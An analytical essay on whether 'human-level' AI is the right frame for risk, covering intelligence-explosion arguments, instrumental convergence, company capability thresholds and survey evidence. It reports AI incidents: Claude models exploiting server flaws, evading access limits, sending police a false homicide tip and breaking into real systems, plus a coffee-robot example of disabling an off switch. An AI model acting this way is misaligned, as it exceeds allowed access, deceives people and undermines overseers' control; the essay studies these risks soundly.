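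Good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are deeper and more cautious, and argues that more capable researchers would still face the harder problems that remain.

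The slowest part of research can also limit how fast the whole goes. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would go only ten times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Physical limits on chips are a related problem. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can put only so much power through a chip before it overheats.

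Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, the same kind of curve as the r = 2 case, to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

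Chalmers argued that growth would continue because more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Turing, who was not very different from an average person but helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

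Thorstad is right about Chalmers's example, but diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. Suppose a fixed team of researchers improves AI at a speed of A^0.5, where A is the AI's capability, so that each doubling takes the team longer than the last. If AI replaces the team, and AI twice as capable does twice as much research, the speed becomes A × A^0.5, or A^1.5. Growth is then explosive even though ideas are getting harder to find. To prevent this, ideas would have to get harder to find so quickly that the fixed team's yearly progress didn't rise at all as AI improved.

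Thorstad's own example of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, illustrates the point. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace by spending far more on it. But the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same period. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, instead of only about eighteenfold, the doublings would have come faster and faster. However, transistors don't do research, and nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at a similar rate.

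The argument from performance depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad asked in 2024 for a measure that showed consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, which have doubled regularly, are now a good candidate, although developers have also been increasing their spending very quickly.

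Bottlenecks are a better objection, because an AI that is twice as capable may not do twice as much research if it has to wait for chips to run its experiments. But a bottleneck that limits research to ten times its present speed would still allow a decade of progress in a year. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. Twenty years would still be very little time to learn to control such machines.

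Thorstad has shown that nobody has good evidence for sustained explosive growth over many orders of magnitude, but not that growth would stop at a safe level. The argument about catastrophe requires only enough growth for the machines to overpower us, and experts disagree about how likely that is. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, records that some experts saw AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software, but it recommends preparing for extreme scenarios now.

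### AI research by AI in 2026

Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research, and there is now some evidence on how much it helps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is not ideal.

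If Claude instantly finished the 26 per cent of research work that it leads, and people took as long as before over the other 74 per cent, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total speedup could be larger.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) summarises the findings: Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

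The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

METR's finding is consistent with r below 1 or above it, depending on how the scores relate to A. If the scores measure A directly, then with r at 0.5 the pace of improvement doubles once A has quadrupled, and no explosion follows. If each extra point instead represents the same percentage gain in A, a doubled pace means that A is doubling twice as often. In that case, if better AI is the cause, r must have been above 1 for at least that period. Nobody has a natural unit of AI capability with which to decide between these readings.

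Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. This counts against Thorstad in the short run, but a twofold speed-up is a very small part of the growth he discussed. According to a summary by Globaia, AI was still mostly helping researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

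To work without those researchers, AI would need what they call research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the last two in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each contestant could only describe experiments, which a separate AI coded and ran on a single chip for up to 40 hours, so programming skill made no difference.

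The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, when both got equally good results. It was about thirty times cheaper, at $282 a run compared with $9,123. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. This matters for the bottleneck in chips because a researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments gets twice as much out of the same hardware.

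Other results from the same test were less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth did not accelerate. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though this could be chance because there were so few problems.

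They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for ideas that were not already in the literature and found none. The experts' submissions contained no new inventions either, and forty hours on one chip is probably not enough to expect one, so this result doesn't show that AI can't be original.

Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for its staff. Models also seem to be worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Another human researcher would agree about 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by AI with the papers that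 researchers went on to publish. The AI predicted the broad directions of research well, but fell far behind on specific approaches.

AI in late 2026 was therefore very good at research when somebody else had chosen the problem and it had a clear score. It could speed up the people who choose the problems, but not replace them. Choosing problems becomes the bottleneck if it improves much more slowly than running experiments. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if their trend carried over to the leading laboratories, one forecasting model's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

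### Humans and gorillas

The gorilla analogy is supposed to show that if AI became far more intelligent than people, it would also become more powerful than them. Russell observes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on what we decide.

Russell attributes human power over gorillas to intelligence, but the timing doesn't fit very well. People have had brains of about the present size for at least 200,000 years, and for nearly all that time they were no great threat to gorillas. Hunting with guns, logging and mining have endangered gorillas in the last century or two, and it took many people to develop guns and chainsaws.

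François Chollet made a similar argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks most of our intelligence is outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that an exceptional brain without them would achieve very little. No person has designed a brain better than their own, and Chollet doubts that a single AI would manage it either. Civilisation improves its own abilities, but only through the work of billions of people.

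The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied them in eating nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared, but didn't know how to prepare it. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him. Burke and Wills had normal human brains but lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

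If Chollet and Henrich are right, the history of humans and gorillas shows that a species that accumulates knowledge can dominate one that doesn't. Better brains made that accumulation possible, so intelligence still matters, but people already accumulate knowledge, and there may be no comparable advantage left for a machine to gain over us. A machine somewhat more intelligent than a person might be like a brilliant colleague. Brilliant people don't usually come to dominate everyone else, and few heads of government are even the most intelligent person in their cabinet.

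This weakens the argument about a single brilliant machine, but it makes large groups of AI agents look more dangerous. A language model starts with much of our written culture, and copies of it can share what they learn far more directly than people can. If power comes from many minds pooling their knowledge, a hundred thousand agents might become powerful even if none were smarter than a good engineer. The argument would then depend on far less self-improvement than Good had in mind.

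Pooling knowledge is hard, though, because a lot of it isn't written down. The Yandruwandha didn't write down how to prepare nardoo, and the same is true of a lot of modern know-how, such as how to keep an old factory running. Agents would also need land, electricity and machines, which belong to people. People cooperate with the help of reputations, laws and punishments that took a long time to develop, whereas agents working for rival companies would have owners with opposing interests.

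Humans harmed gorillas without uniting against them. They fought each other throughout, and some of the damage to gorillas was a by-product of human wars. Machines that were divided among themselves could harm us in the same way, much as Gubrud feared that automated armies would catch humanity in the crossfire.

The analogy also leaves out our biggest advantage, which is that we design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. People choose what to train an AI on, test it before they release it and can retrain it if they dislike the result. How much this helps depends on whether they can give an AI the goals they want.

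### Goals and the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this drive evolved in social animals, for which high rank meant more food and offspring. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another. He argues that a machine, which has no such evolutionary history, would want to dominate us only if somebody built it that way.

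He is probably right about the drive to dominate, but a conflict doesn't require one. The people who cut down the gorillas' forests wanted timber and farmland, and hardly any of them wanted to dominate gorillas.

The usual reply to LeCun is therefore that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't value its own existence, but it has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

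Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 points. If it loses 0.01 points by disabling its off switch but removes that risk, its expected score rises to 0.99, so a robot that maximises its expected score will disable the switch.

In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goals. If the robot lost half a point for disabling the switch, it could expect only 0.49 points from doing so and would leave the switch alone. That penalty would protect the switch, but the robot could still lock the kitchen door or tell the person at the switch that there was a fire upstairs. The designers would need to penalize every such trick the robot might devise, which gets harder as it becomes more inventive than they are.

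LeCun's opponents often overlook how weak a machine's reasons for seizing resources can be. Nearly everybody could use more money and so has some reason to rob a bank, but very few people do, because most would probably be caught and most think robbery is wrong. Likewise, a machine with a five-minute task has little use for a power station, and a machine that would probably fail to seize one has good reason not to try. The reasons become strong when the goal is open-ended and the machine is powerful enough to succeed, so the premise about goals is most worrying if the premise about power is true.

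Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designers can reliably choose a machine's goals. Developers train a modern AI until it performs well, rather than writing its goals as instructions, and it may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provided energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

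The sucralose example illustrates well how training can go wrong, but AI developers, unlike evolution, can look for unwanted behaviour and train the model again. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value. These are reasons to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a serious conflict is nearly certain, but they don't make one unlikely.

Self-improvement could make such mistakes worse, because each generation of AI would help train the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could become "more frequent but less understood" until people lost control.

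AI agents already do harmful things that their developers don't want. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in October 2026 in which agents tried to exploit Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The attempt doesn't imply that the agents wanted to dominate Epoch, and it falls far short of seeking power over people in general.

### Doing without "human level"

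The argument doesn't need the premise that AI will reach human level. Self-improvement requires AI that can do AI research, and the systems of 2026 already do some of that research while falling short of people at other work. An AI that could do all of it might still be unable to manage a hotel. The growth equation doesn't require a human baseline either, since A = 1 can stand for any starting point.

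The premise about goals also holds, and it needs no rewording. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether it is more or less intelligent than they are.

The premise about power still needs a comparison with people, because whether AI systems could gain control depends on their opponents' abilities as well as their own. But those opponents would be governments and companies that could use computers, laws and other AI systems, so a human brain is a poor basis for the comparison. Only some abilities would matter, such as breaking into computers, making money and persuading officials. A group of AI agents could be better than its opponents at all of these and still be very bad at most of what people do.

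Without the idea of "human level", people can't use the comparison with gorillas to show that intelligence in general brings power. They have to argue that particular abilities would let machines defeat particular opponents. That argument takes more work, but others can check it, for example by testing whether AI agents can break into a well-defended bank. Dropping "human level" also means there may be no obvious moment to start worrying, because an AI could become dangerous while still failing at jobs an office would give a trainee.

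## Risk arguments that do not need the comparison

If an AI could be dangerous while failing at a trainee's work, then matching people in general is not necessary for danger. It isn't sufficient either, as a few cases show:

| System | Human level? | Dangerous? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above it at chess, with no other abilities | No | Winning at chess gives nobody power over anything else |
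| Narrow tool for designing pathogens | Only at one task, if at all | Yes, if the user has a laboratory | It supplies a step that very few people can do |
| System equal to an average adult but costing more than one | Yes | Not very | Anyone who wanted its help could hire a person for less |
| Agent that is excellent at hacking and poor at remembering | No | Yes | Many break-ins are over before memory matters |

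The chess engine is the easiest case. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, gave chess-playing bots as an example of AI at the company's lowest safety level.

The pathogen tool could be dangerous without being able to hold a conversation. But its user would still have to make the organism and find a way to spread it, so the danger depends on who has the tool. Trained microbiologists who lacked only a design might be able to make a weapon with it, but a teenager would still be far from having one.

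An AI that matches an average adult but costs more is less safe than it looks. If it cost four times as much as a person and its price halved every year, the two would cost the same within two years. Some buyers would also pay extra for obedience. A secret police force, for example, might pay double for staff who read private messages all night and never refuse.

The hacking agent resembles GPT-6 Astra, whose poor memory lowered its score on ARC-AGI-3. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber attack. Poor memory would be a greater handicap in a long campaign, where an attacker has to keep track of stolen passwords for months, but the agent's owner could give it a file for notes.

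### Capability thresholds

AI companies already deal with uneven systems like these by setting capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that call for stronger precautions whatever else a model can do. The precautions include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the model.

The table paraphrases the main thresholds at three companies. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and AI research come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

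| Company | Biological weapons | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new one | No threshold | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts make a highly dangerous new one | Critical: finds unknown flaws and exploits them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Critical: automates AI research fully, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
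| Google DeepMind | Gives people with modest resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Gives attackers enough help to do the same | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Several of these thresholds still compare AI with people, but only with particular people doing a particular job. Anthropic's higher biology threshold compares a model with world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model meets it, whatever its other abilities, if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could develop a weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19 by using the model instead of recruiting one of these specialists.

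In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower biology threshold. In November, the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic had begun using the stricter protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out the danger, as Mowshowitz described in *Claude 4 You*. To test how much models of that period helped, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

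This is somewhat reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If ten people had finished with AI and five without it, the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant. The people with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though that could be chance. Developers have also released much better models since the trial.

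Scientists are also a concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A trial with novices can't show how much AI helps scientists, who already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

Under Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubled pace means two years' normal progress in one. If AI would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, it would have to improve by a factor of 81, and AI's own contribution would have to plausibly explain much of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, however, the company had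 said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to being able to replace all its researchers.

These statements are compatible, because the announcement was about where the company's research was heading and the other statement was about one model. Acting on a forecast makes sense, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Outsiders can't check the forecast, though they can check a little more about the past. METR, which saw Anthropic's unredacted risk report from August, calculated that the report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the old pace, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

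Anthropic declared that a threshold for dangerous AI research had been met while it still needed its human researchers. Someone who planned to act only once AI matched a human researcher would have had no reason to act yet.

The main weakness of thresholds is that companies write their own and can change them. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in both April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. The revision might have made the rules stricter, and OpenAI's new monitoring did add about 20 per cent to computing costs. But a company that is about to cross a threshold is badly placed to decide where it should be set.

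Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. The company still plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development, and to work on much stronger security. But it describes the strictest precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow them alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promises to delay its work if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are equally careful, but neither condition is likely to hold in a close race.

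### Harm from access and behaviour

Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends mostly on how people use an AI. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Such a system needs only a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and for subterfuge, because a system with this access can do more damage than a more capable one without it.

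Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some small harms of this kind. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around fees and access restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

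Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case involving Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

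Writing that tip took no more skill than a twelve-year-old has, and most children of that age would have known not to send it. The model could do harm because it had access to a live website, its instructions had a gap, and nobody noticed for more than two months. Making the model as intelligent as a person would not have fixed any of these problems, though a more capable model might have realised that the form was real and that the police would read it. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

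The damage went no further than the police form, since the department treated the tip as spam, and Anthropic says all the cases had "minimal real-world impact". More serious incidents required more skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the open internet. These incidents depended heavily on the models' hacking ability and very little on their other abilities.

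A model's score on a general test is therefore a poor guide to what it might damage, because the test doesn't measure what the model is connected to. None of this shows that a weak model could cause a catastrophe.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the comparison because of what it implies about people. She argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. In her view, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do and is also stronger, while a cheetah isn't superhuman just because it can outrun us. She thinks AI has no feelings or experiences, so calling it superhuman for finishing tasks quickly implies that finishing tasks is all there is to being human.

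At a conference in 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. By her account, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. He was defending the claim that a machine could one day have everything a human mind has, which doesn't really answer her question of why people use the word "superhuman" for machines that don't have all of it.

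Bengio has a better reply in his own definition of superhuman AI, as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". The definition leaves out feelings because the danger doesn't depend on them. A machine that shut down a power grid would do the same damage whether or not it felt anything. Vallor would probably agree, since she shares his concern about unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure. She objects only that nobody needs the word "superhuman" to argue for controlling it, and she is right, since "able to shut down a power grid without help" is a clearer warning.

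Her history is less convincing. She accuses OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" for replacing the old goal of matching the human mind with that of doing economically valuable work. But definitions based on performance are as old as the term AGI. Gubrud's definition was already about industrial and military work and did not require consciousness.

Vallor is also right that OpenAI's definition leaves out most of what matters in a life, such as playing with your children. The omission is a problem only if people treat the definition as a measure of human worth. A driving test leaves out the same things, and nobody thinks less of parenthood because of it. Vallor believes people do make this mistake about AI, and reports that when she says ChatGPT is merely generating expected patterns of language, somebody often answers, "But so are we." This reply shows that some people see humans this way, but not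 that the word "superhuman" led them to do so.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Other critics think the comparison draws attention to the wrong part of the process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes.

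Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may soon design drugs much faster than people can, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. The date when AI matches a human chemist is therefore a poor guide to when patients will get better treatment. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether regulators could make testing faster and still keep it safe, a question that people who want to protect existing institutions often leave out.

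They contrast their position with "technological determinism", the belief that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing down AI because they expect nothing else to protect us. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". If they are right, the comparison with humans and gorillas is misleading.

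*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the earlier essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it would not show that the essay is wrong.

A better objection is that institutions slow down helpful uses of AI much more than harmful ones. A hospital needs approval before it lets an AI prescribe drugs, but a criminal can use an AI to break into the hospital's computers without approval. Kapoor and colleagues answer that society should become more resilient, so that successful attacks do less damage. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The hospital could, for example, limit the damage from an attack by keeping good backups, and it could start doing so without knowing how close AI is to human level.

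Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where researchers can use a new model as soon as it works and don't need a regulator's permission to make the next one. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but think most tests of it rely too much on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their own test, AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. This is good evidence that those agents couldn't do open-ended research, but it is evidence only about capability. If later agents pass the test, slow institutions elsewhere will do little to slow AI research.

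### Whole jobs and human review

There is still a good case for paying attention to human level. If an AI can do only nine-tenths of a job, the employer still needs a person for the rest, and that person can refuse an order or report a crime. Gubrud thought human reluctance limited wars, and Brynjolfsson feared that workers would lose their bargaining power. That reluctance and bargaining power disappear completely only when AI can do the last tenth too.

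This threshold is real and does depend on machines equalling people, but machines would reach it at different times for different jobs. They could replace censors years before they could replace soldiers, and a government that had replaced both might still need people to mend the roads. A dictator would therefore need far less than machines that could match people at every job.

Human level also matters for supervision because people mostly supervise AI by checking its work, and a reviewer who knows less than the author will miss mistakes, especially deliberate ones. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research. Anthropic's policy also says that AI might eventually do much of the analysis behind the company's safety assessments, in which case people would have to consider whether AI had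 tampered with the evidence.

People can lose the ability to check an AI's work well before it reaches human level or well after. Computers can verify a formal proof that no mathematician has time to read. But there can also be too much work for reviewers to read, even if they would understand every word. When Anthropic looked for more cases like its four security incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer reading. Anthropic had Claude read those, which would have taken one person about 77 years at a minute per transcript and 2,000 hours a year.

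Perhaps the best argument for keeping the comparison is that any list of thresholds will leave something out. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyber attack or for persuasion, although AI now out-argues champion debaters. A machine that could do everything people can do could do every harmful thing they can, including those missing from the list. Human level is therefore a useful backstop, but a late one, because an AI could cross many of the dangerous thresholds before reaching it.

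In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A relative limit makes sense if the aim is to stay in control, because control depends on the gap between people and AI, and people with better tools could safely handle better AI. But to enforce the limit, somebody would have to measure the gap, which means deciding which abilities to test and whether the people tested could use AI.

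## How the wording affects beliefs, contracts and laws

To enforce the kind of limit that Altman and Brockman want, a government would have to write a comparison between AI and people into law. Microsoft and OpenAI have already put such a comparison into a contract, and two members of Congress have put one into a bill. Many people also believe that talk of human-level AI and superintelligence makes the public afraid.

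One claim is that people who compare advanced AI with the human brain are more afraid of it than others, which a survey can show. Another is that the comparison causes the fear. Showing that takes an experiment, because people who are already frightened may prefer frightening words. A third claim is that the wording changes how companies and governments act, regardless of how anyone feels. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality.

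The content of an argument, and not only its wording, can frighten people. Hinton grew more worried after he decided that digital networks might learn better than brains, which was a change in his view of the machines themselves. Wording has an effect of its own only if people who are given the same facts in different words reach different conclusions.

### Who is afraid of AI

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. The groups differed over how much AI safety matters, but 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Unless the "tool" group was small, many of its members must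 have agreed.

Field's survey supports the claim about correlation but doesn't establish causation. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which Russell's coffee robot illustrates, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who come across them, but people who aren't worried also have little reason to read about AI safety.

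Unlike many surveys, Field's defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, possibly with other advanced abilities. A system could meet this definition even if it were very bad at running a shop, but matching an average adult at everything would not be enough.

To find the source of the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Yet both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

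The sceptics accepted that machines would overtake us, but still gave a risk less than a hundredth as high as the worried group's. The two groups differed partly over speed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics answered 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. There were only 22 participants, and the institute picked them because they disagreed, so their answers don't show how common each view is. But they do show that a person can expect AI to surpass human beings without being very afraid of it, which counts against the idea that the comparison with people produces the fear.

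The general public may even like AI more when they see it as more human. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of Americans over twelve months. They scored each metaphor for how human and how warm it made AI seem. Over the year, the average scores rose by 34 per cent for human-likeness and 41 per cent for warmth. The scores explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI.

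However, someone can trust today's chatbots enough to ask them for recipes and still fear that their successors will cause a catastrophe. The two averages could also have risen together for unrelated reasons, such as better products.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the company's own staff with American adults, both surveyed in August. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ in how quickly they expect it to improve.

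AI company staff see unreleased models and probably know more about the pace of progress. But people who expect great things of AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees gain financially if they are right. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also covers only what people expect AI to achieve, not how dangerous they think it is.

### One event, two dates

The best evidence that wording changes beliefs comes from AI Impacts surveys that asked researchers when machines would be able to do everything people do. The surveys asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others, chosen at random, when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

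These should be nearly the same event. A machine that could do every task in a surgeon's day better and more cheaply than the surgeon could presumably do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts also told both groups to consider only whether automation was feasible, and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the dates were decades apart:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of doing every task by | 50% chance of automating every occupation by | Gap |
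|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figures, which come from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 774 of whom answered the question about occupations. All of them answered before the models of 2026 existed, so the predicted dates are mostly of historical interest. The gap matters more because it appeared in every survey.

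The 69-year difference may not be due only to the word "occupation", because the questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about a real surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured a "task" as desk work and an "occupation" as also involving manual work. AI Impacts doesn't know which of these differences mattered most.

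Changing the substance of the question seems to have made less difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a much lower standard, under which machines had to do only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2060, almost exactly the date that the 2016 respondents had given for every task. The lower standard should have brought the date forward, because the last tenth of tasks ought to include the hardest ones.

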